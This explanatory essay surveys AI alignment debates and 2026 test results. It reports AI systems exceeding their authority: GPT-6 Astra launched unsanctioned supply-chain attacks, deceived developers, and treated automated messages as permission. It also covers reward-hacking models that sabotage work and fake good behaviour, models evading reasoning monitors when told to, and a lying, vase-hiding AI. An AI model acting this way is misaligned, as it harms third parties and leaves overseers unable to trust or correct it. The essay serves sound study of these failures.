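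Richard Ngo, who had asked the question about matter and energy, thought the evolution analogy alone couldn't distinguish good plans from bad ones, because any successful plan will use some difference between evolution and AI development. For instance, developers can at least try to look inside a network, whereas nothing in evolution inspected animals' brains to see what they wanted. Ngo also asked why raising a child shouldn't count as an example of developing an intelligence.

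After the review appeared, Ngo said he could see why Soares was worried but not why he was so confident. He gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Soares had said he could already see why the clever ideas other people were relying on would fail. Ngo answered that an unexpected solution would be one Soares had not yet considered. This is a reason to be less certain of disaster, but it doesn't help anyone judge an existing plan.

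The review used one imagined speaker to represent both Rohin Shah and Ngo. Shah agreed with the review that his plans didn't deal much with a sharp left turn. He considered such a turn unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the futures he did expect. Whether this is a fault in his plans depends on whether the forecast of a sharp left turn is right. Shah had tried to understand that forecast and still didn't find it convincing.

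Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI supports, accepted more of the argument. She said evolution selects an organism's whole behaviour at once, while many AI designs learn separately how the world works and what earns reward, then use both to plan. Planning should extend well to new situations, because the AI can test a plan in its own model before acting. Learning the goal is harder, since the goal is complicated and people's examples of it may contain systematic errors.

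In Kosoy's solution, the AI would treat the user as one of the programs running in the universe and work out what that program is trying to achieve. It would use only the user's past behaviour, so it couldn't make its job easier by changing what the user wants. Kosoy also worries that the AI might believe some powerful being is simulating it, a danger similar to the one Christiano raised for the diamond maximiser. She proposes a filter that rejects such beliefs, but says nobody has yet shown that it would be enough.

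Like Pope, Turner disputed Kosoy's account of evolution, arguing that evolution shaped people's decisions only indirectly, through how they learn. Kosoy replied that by "behaviour" she had meant everything an organism does, including how it learns. They seem to have agreed about the biology, but Turner still thought the comparison between genetic fitness and human values was misleading.

Another reader asked what it would mean for evolution to make a species fit, because biologists usually measure fitness relative to other members of the species. If one type leaves 1.2 descendants per individual and another leaves 1.5, the first has a relative fitness of 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 and the second has a relative fitness of 1. If a still more successful type appears, both figures fall, although neither type has changed. This makes fitness a poor match for the fixed score that developers use in training.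 But the analogy can still hold, since people who use contraception are not trying to spread their genes.

Ronny Fernandez didn't think the evolution analogy was what had originally convinced people. He argued that ideal rational agency has a short description, so many different processes will arrive at something close to it, while human values and corrigibility have long descriptions, so processes can easily fail to arrive at them. This argument avoids the questions about biology, but it relies on his sense of which descriptions are short. Kosoy thinks that "what this user wants" may be simpler to define than corrigibility.

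### Byrnes's story of Ev

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, and offers another. In his, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them brains that learn during their lives, along with innate drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests a few groups in Africa and they behave as she hoped, so she leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and using their curiosity to explore video games, and hardly any men would pay their life savings to become sperm donors.

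Ev chooses the drives deliberately, as developers choose rewards, and people's learning during their lives corresponds to the AI's training. The story therefore avoids Turner's complaint about confusing evolution with learning. Ev went wrong because people later invented things that didn't exist when she ran her tests, and so faced choices she had never seen them make, not because her tests were careless.

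Some writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans have not died out and many still want children. Byrnes replies that the story doesn't specify what she would have wanted in every new situation. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, for example, she might see this as a success or a catastrophe. He thinks the important lesson is that even a careful designer would be surprised.

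Byrnes attributes the surprise to a cycle in which people produce new ideas, reject the ones that don't make sense, and build on the rest. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep creating new options for itself. He wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models couldn't yet do it to any significant degree.

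Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope defend the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarises their case, knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he opposes making one. An AI that had learned its preferences from people could likewise oppose a super-plague long before it could make one, and could ask when unsure.

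Byrnes thinks the disagreement is partly about how closely people supervise the AI. Ev was away for 100,000 years. If people take part in every round of discovery, they can say what they think of each new option as it appears. If the AI works alone, it has to apply its early preferences to options that nobody considered. He is mostly pessimistic because he doubts that people will keep up. He expects the change to be more gradual than a single training run, but fears that developers will waste the year or two of warning.

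If Byrnes is right, Soares rejects Drexler's services and the reporter in the vault because he expects that people won't be able to review every step. Both would look much better if people could.

### Hebbar's exercises

Later in 2022 the real Hebbar, whose views Soares had placed among those that assume the problem away, wrote exercises for people applying to work with him and Soares. MIRI planned prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers. One exercise is a version of the diamond task with infinite computing power. Applicants have to write detailed pseudocode and list every difficulty they notice, because a description in words can hide how hard a component is to specify.

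Another exercise asks applicants to choose an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, then describe the training in as much detail as possible. They pick two or three arguments from *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, and explain what each one means for the proposal. If an argument seems right, they describe exactly how the training would go wrong. They also look for flaws in the argument, suggest a change to the proposal and say whether the change would work. Hebbar's list of options includes eliciting latent knowledge, but he points out that this is a problem, not a proposal, so applicants who choose it have to say how they would use a solution.

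Suppose an applicant chooses debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who wins. The task, one of Hebbar's examples, is to protect a diamond from robbers and drones by controlling the machinery in its vault. A planner suggests how to run the vault each night. One debater argues that the plan will keep the diamond safe, and the second argues that it won't. If the judge believes the first debater, training rewards that debater and the planner. Otherwise, it rewards the second debater. The 10,000 practice debates are about a real vault, so the developers know the truth only about thefts they have staged themselves.

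One argument on Yudkowsky's list is that people make systematic mistakes when they judge an AI, and the AI can learn to exploit those mistakes. Suppose that in 500 of the debates the critic correctly warns about a fault in the camera's memory. The judge knows nothing about memory chips and dismisses 400 of these warnings. Training then rewards the planner 400 times for unsafe plans that all depend on the same kind of fault, so the planner learns to use it.

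This argument may fail, because the critic might be able to break its warning into small claims that the judge can check. For example, it could point to two lines in the camera's records that should match and don't. But this won't work if the fault has no explanation short enough for the judge to follow, which is the difficulty ARC raised about the vault.

Another argument on the list is that an AI's abilities generalize further than its alignment. Debaters that want to tell the truth and debaters that want to win may behave identically as long as the judge can catch most lies. If they suddenly become much better at persuasion, only the first kind stays honest. But the argument is weaker if their skill grows slowly and the developers keep giving the judge better tools. The applicant would have to say how fast the debaters improve and give evidence for it.

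The developers could modify the plan by staging thefts in a random 5% of the debates and rewarding everyone in those debates according to the truth, whatever the judge decides. If the memory faults are spread evenly, this covers 25 of the 500. The judge would still get 380 of the other 475 wrong and 95 right. For honesty to earn more than exploiting the fault, 25*w* + 95 has to exceed 380, where *w* is how much each staged case counts compared with an ordinary one. The developers would have to count each staged case about twelve times as much.

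That might fix the memory fault, and the developers could also stage any other kinds of theft they think of. But they can't stage a theft that only a superhuman AI could invent. In the instructions, Hebbar asks whether more brainstorming would help or whether a deeper obstacle blocks every similar idea, and there seems to be a deeper obstacle here. Any plan that relies only on feedback about cases people understand has the same gap. Such a plan might still work, because the debaters might be honest anyway. The gap doesn't affect plans that also examine what happens inside the AI.

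### Yudkowsky's corrigibility challenge

Yudkowsky set another test in 2022, after a popular comment on *AGI Ruin* claimed that many other people could have written it. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* invited readers to list their own principles for building an AI that carries out one limited task without destroying the world. Yudkowsky planned to publish his own list, written for an online novel, in a day or so. It ran to 2,169 words and had taken him one afternoon. He doubted the challenge would persuade anyone, and admitted that he might well fail a test that someone else had designed around what they found easy.

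One reader wrote fifteen principles in about forty minutes. They included penalising the AI slightly for every step of its reasoning, and setting up fast outside programs that react to unusual behaviour. Another was to penalise the AI heavily for disturbing certain objects unrelated to its task, without telling it which ones. Someone called the list the best so far.

The most disputed item was an AI whose final aim is to stop existing, and for which completing its task is the simplest way to do so. A critic thought that a powerful AI of this kind might destroy the world to make sure nobody ever rebuilt the AI. A defender compared it to a good teacher, who wants students to manage without help one day but doesn't abandon them in the first lesson. The comparison describes an attractive AI, but the principle as written includes nothing like the teacher's concern for the students.

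Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that a long list was the wrong way to approach corrigibility. He would rather understand what makes a system corrigible in the first place. He imagined an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning somebody's house, and described four things it could do next. With invented scores out of ten, they look like this:

| What the AI does | Score if the owner knew everything | Score the owner actually gives |
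|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner | 7 | 7 |
| Clears up and doesn't mention it | 5 | 5 |
| Makes a weak attempt to hide it, and the owner finds out | 2 | 2 |
| Buys a matching vase and lies convincingly | 0 | 10 |

High-scoring behaviour falls into two groups, honest and thoroughly deceptive, and the behaviour between them scores worse. Christiano sees the same pattern when an owner asks an AI to switch itself off. The AI scores well if it obeys, badly if it resists and fails, and well if it overpowers the owner. He thinks this pattern clearly separates corrigible behaviour from incorrigible behaviour, even though nobody can list everything corrigibility includes. Developers with a good model of which actions people rate highly might need relatively few examples to teach an AI to tell the two groups apart.

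Readers asked how this would keep an AI in the right group of behaviours. Training might skip over the low-scoring behaviour. The groups might also connect in the real world, where an AI has far more than four options and could, for example, distract its owner or argue about what the owner really wants. Christiano conceded that he couldn't define a space of behaviours in which the groups were fully separate, and said that anyone who could would probably have solved the problem. He still thought that sceptics should explain why the distinction breaks down, because another list of ways to cheat wouldn't show that it does.

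## Whether the tests say anything about trained language models

Most of the imagined AIs in these tasks have one explicit goal and pursue it as far as they can. A language model learns from human writing, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. A current model asked to fill a cauldron by directing a broom would very probably stop when the cauldron was full, even without a formula for what Mickey wants. Some people conclude that the tasks describe a kind of AI that nobody is building.

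### Did GPT-4 solve part of the problem?

Matthew Barnett made this case carefully in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He discusses an old essay by Yudkowsky about a genie. You want your mother rescued from a building, so you wish for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. The wish left out her health and nearly everything else you cared about. Barnett points out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what people meant, not just what they literally wrote.

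MIRI's usual reply is that it always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 might not care. But he says MIRI had also expected trouble with value identification, which means obtaining a function that can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understood human values wouldn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett thought its moral judgments were nearly as good as an average person's. Developers might soon be able to show a similar model any outcome *o* and use its answer in a utility function:

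U(o) = the model's rating of o

They would still have to make an AI care about U, but Mickey would no longer need to list floods, deaths and everything else he wants the broom to avoid.

The historical part of the argument seems right. In his talk about the cauldron, Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's scoring rule left out other things Mickey cares about. Rob Bensinger, who edited Soares's review of alignment plans, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. Bensinger had once explained that programmers couldn't simply tell a young AI to adopt good values when it became clever enough to understand them, because somebody would have to write that instruction in code and the machine wouldn't understand what the programmers meant by it. Developers can now write the instruction in English, and a model will mostly understand what they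 mean.

It is harder to settle whether an average person's judgment is good enough. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more, since Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgments already in an ordinary person's brain. One critic replied that a more powerful AI needs a more exact goal. If one plan in 10,000 is a bad plan that the model wrongly gives top marks, an AI that considers three plans has about a 0.03% chance of finding one, but an AI that searches a million plans will find about a hundred. This is Turner's objection to planners that seek high grades. Barnett's function could therefore work well in a household robot and still be dangerous in a superintelligence.

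Barnett also predicted that near-future AI systems wouldn't fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. This has held up well for everyday requests. A year later he still stood by his argument, though he regretted his careless wording, which had led many readers to think he was accusing MIRI of expecting AI not to understand people.

In 2026 a LessWrong contributor went further and argued that language models had proved that alignment is tractable, though not solved. In 2014 Nick Bostrom had described how hard it would be to define happiness in a programming language, where every definition must ultimately reduce to operations on a computer's memory. A language model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word. Knowing the meaning doesn't make the model try to help anyone, but further training can. OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT on examples of instructions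 followed well, and people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The contributor admitted that users can trick models into ignoring their training, that models sometimes misbehave without being tricked, and that a model has to behave well only until its short memory is cleared. A model can also learn things from training that its developers didn't intend. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage work and fake good behaviour. If the developers told the model during training that such cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. This fix took little effort, which supports the contributor's optimism, but developers had to discover the problem before they could fix it. Soares had raised a similar worry about Turner's diamond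 recipe, that an AI may learn goals nobody chose from its rewards.

### What the cauldron was supposed to show

A defender of the cauldron example said its point was always that even a small job is hard to express as a ranking of possible worlds, not that an AI might misunderstand the word "fill". The top-ranked world must have a full cauldron and no serious damage, and the defender saw no obvious trick, including training, that would make it easier to give an AI such a ranking.

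A critic replied that small jobs don't require an AI to maximise any ranking of worlds. People can already connect a language model to a robot and give it orders in English. The critic argued that something must be wrong with MIRI's theory if it predicts that training can't aim an AI at a modest task, because engineers do this every day. The critic guessed that MIRI would answer that ordinary engineering will stop working once AI systems produce plans that people can't supervise.

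That answer is consistent with what engineers have achieved so far, but it means that success on today's versions of the cauldron task can't count against the theory. Another participant suggested looking at how training methods behave as models grow. If a method works on a series of increasingly large models, developers have some reason to expect it to work on the next size up. This is a good way to find problems that grow gradually, but it would be less useful for a problem that appears only when a model becomes able to deceive the people checking it, as in Soares's sharp left turn.

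Another participant asked readers to imagine that, by 2029, somebody builds a robot that cleans a room well, breaks no vases, respects ordinary moral rules and lets its owner switch it off. The participant thought people should admit that this would solve a substantial part of the alignment problem, but doubted that everyone on LessWrong would. Such a robot would succeed at the task Krakovna and Turner studied in small artificial worlds. It would leave Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence largely unaffected, because a cleaning robot's owner can see whether the vases are broken.

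### Splitting the work into small jobs

Developers could also avoid giving any AI a large goal. The engineer who questioned the diamond maximiser proposed splitting the work into small jobs, ending with one to take the finished stones out of a particular machine and clean them. Fences could keep the robots in their own area, and timers could cut off an AI's control if a job took too long. Accidents would still happen, as they already do in factories, but the aim would be to limit the damage.

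MIRI's defender agreed with the engineer and wanted developers to use the weakest AI that could do each job. Another participant thought the method was sensible but would call it building reliable tools, not alignment, since nobody has to give the AI any values. The proposal answers the objection that the diamond task is unrealistic, and it also makes the task less relevant to anyone who can get the results they want from small jobs.

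However, somebody has to write the list of jobs. People can do this for a diamond factory because they already know how to make synthetic diamond. They can divide the work sensibly and recognise a bad layout. If nobody knew how to make the product, the first job would be to invent a method, which might need as much intelligence as the original task. The century-long plan for copying a strawberry avoids this problem only by giving researchers a lot of time.

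Even a low error rate adds up over many jobs. Suppose an AI exceeds its instructions in one job out of 1,000 on average. Over 1,000 jobs, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If people check every job and catch 99 out of 100 violations, the chance that they miss at least one is only about 1%. Checking is therefore very effective when a violation is visible within a single job.

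Splitting a large job among several AIs is less effective when the danger comes from how the parts fit together. One AI might choose a cleaning fluid, a second decide where to put a furnace and a third design the ventilation. The factory could still burn down even if each piece of work passed its own inspection. Human engineers deal with this by putting someone in charge of the whole design, but an AI in that role would again have a large job, which would be harder to check.

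The defender worried mainly that other people won't restrict themselves to weak systems. Some will misunderstand the danger or decide it isn't their responsibility, so careful developers would need a way to stop them, and the defender didn't know of one that avoids using dangerously powerful AI. The other participant compared this to fighting reckless virus research by releasing a virus that makes people less interested in doing it. The comparison is a fair warning about pivotal acts, but it leaves open how else to stop careless developers. Commercial developers are already moving towards larger jobs. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI intends GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, for complex professional projects.

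### Models that go beyond their task

The strawberry task ends with an instruction to do nothing else. Researchers can now test a modest version of that instruction by giving an agent a job with stated limits and recording whether it goes outside them. The clearest failures come from tests of hacking skills, which give an agent both a difficult target and the means to attack other targets.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, AISI had connected the agents to the live internet and switched off the classifiers, separate filters that normally block hacking. The instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for. GPT-5.6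 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into its target. AISI thinks the missing explanation may have contributed.

AISI later looked for similar behaviour in a simulation. It listed the result on 28 September under the title *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Astra's methods included deceiving software developers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, so the figures describe what the model tried to do without one of its usual safeguards, not how often the public version would succeed.

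AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. Unclear instructions therefore don't fully explain the attacks, though "occasionally" suggests that clearer instructions made them less frequent.

The runs are also relevant to the argument between Barnett and MIRI. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated message told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the message was probably automated. Astra seems to have understood what permission was and that it might need it, but it sometimes accepted a very poor substitute. This looks closer to the failure MIRI emphasised, in which an AI knows what people would want and does something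 else. The genie in Yudkowsky's essay instead fails because the wish leaves too much out.

According to IT Brief UK, AISI's explanation was that the agent persistently pursued the objective it had been given. The broom does the same. But the broom's scoring rule forces it to keep going, while Astra completed no such attack in about 71% of runs. A trained model has many learned habits, including asking and stopping, and what it does depends on which of them it follows. That makes its behaviour harder to predict from a formula than the broom's, but easier to improve.

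### Evidence that models are improving

OpenAI reported a large improvement between the same two models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test in which an agent faces an impossible or corrupted task and can either exceed its authority or stop and ask for help. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's result, which points in the opposite direction from AISI's:

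| What the test measured | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the task | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | not given | 48% | 0% |

Socket, a software security company, complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings. OpenAI did publish them in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a section on AISI's evaluation and sections on OpenAI's own tests of whether the model obeys warnings and restrictions. OpenAI concluded from all its tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

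Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test resembles a failure the company already knew about and had good reason to train against. AISI's simulation offered a different way to misbehave. A model could learn to stop when a task is impossible without learning to leave outside software alone when a task is merely difficult. If that is what happened, the training fixed one fault but did less to teach the model to follow the general instruction to stay within the task.

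Astra's greater skill may also explain part of the difference. A model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack. GPT-5.5's perfect record might be partly due to its inability to carry out some attacks, just as a weak coffee-making robot leaves the neighbours alone because it can't harm them. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unauthorised attack activities more often.

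A model can show a 0% violation rate in testing and still fail sometimes. A model that breaks its limits in 1% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of passing 300 independent tests without a violation. Over a million similar tasks, it would break its limits about 10,000 times.

In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to a company statement quoted by Bloomberg. Staying within scope is a version of "do nothing else", and OpenAI considered it important enough to cancel a release over it. The statement gives no failure rate, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models in the table.

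The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, after working on stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on whether the model hides obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task. This usefully supplements tests of scope, because an operator can't correct an agent that conceals where it got stuck.

### From the test to the real world, and to stronger models

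Even for present models, a test result may not match behaviour in ordinary use. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra figures, because the model may have noticed signs that the environment was artificial and acted differently. This could have made the measured attack rate too high or too low. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra recognised the simulation in 60% of runs. It might have attacked in 42% of those runs and 10% of the others, or in 20% of those runs and 43% of the others. Both cases would produce the observed 29.2%, but the attack rate when the model believed its surroundings were real would be about four times as high in the second case as in the first.

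OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, which is some evidence that such tests can help compare models. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. One might have expected them to behave best when they thought they were being watched. The comparison covers only one kind of behaviour, and OpenAI was evaluating its own models.

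OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Test builders therefore have to keep improving their simulations to learn as much as they did before. Supervision may also become harder. When OpenAI instructed Astra-class models to evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, the models sometimes succeeded. This weakens one method of checking why a model stayed within its limits, though it doesn't show that the models would evade monitors without being told to.

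A later AISI test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), shows how quickly models' abilities can change. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The test measured ability rather than obedience, because the models were authorised to attack the network. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

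Still, Sol couldn't break into this network, so its conduct couldn't show what a model with that ability would do. Testing Astra directly provides that evidence for Astra, and developers can repeat the test with each new model as long as they can contain it and understand what it did. MIRI's prediction is about an AI that developers can't contain and whose actions they can't understand. Present results can raise or lower our confidence in the training methods that developers will keep using, but they can't include an observation of such an AI.

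AISI says records of earlier incidents are valuable for designing tests, and that its methods could be used on a much larger scale to find related failures. It says a full assessment would also require spotting kinds of failure that no previous model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.
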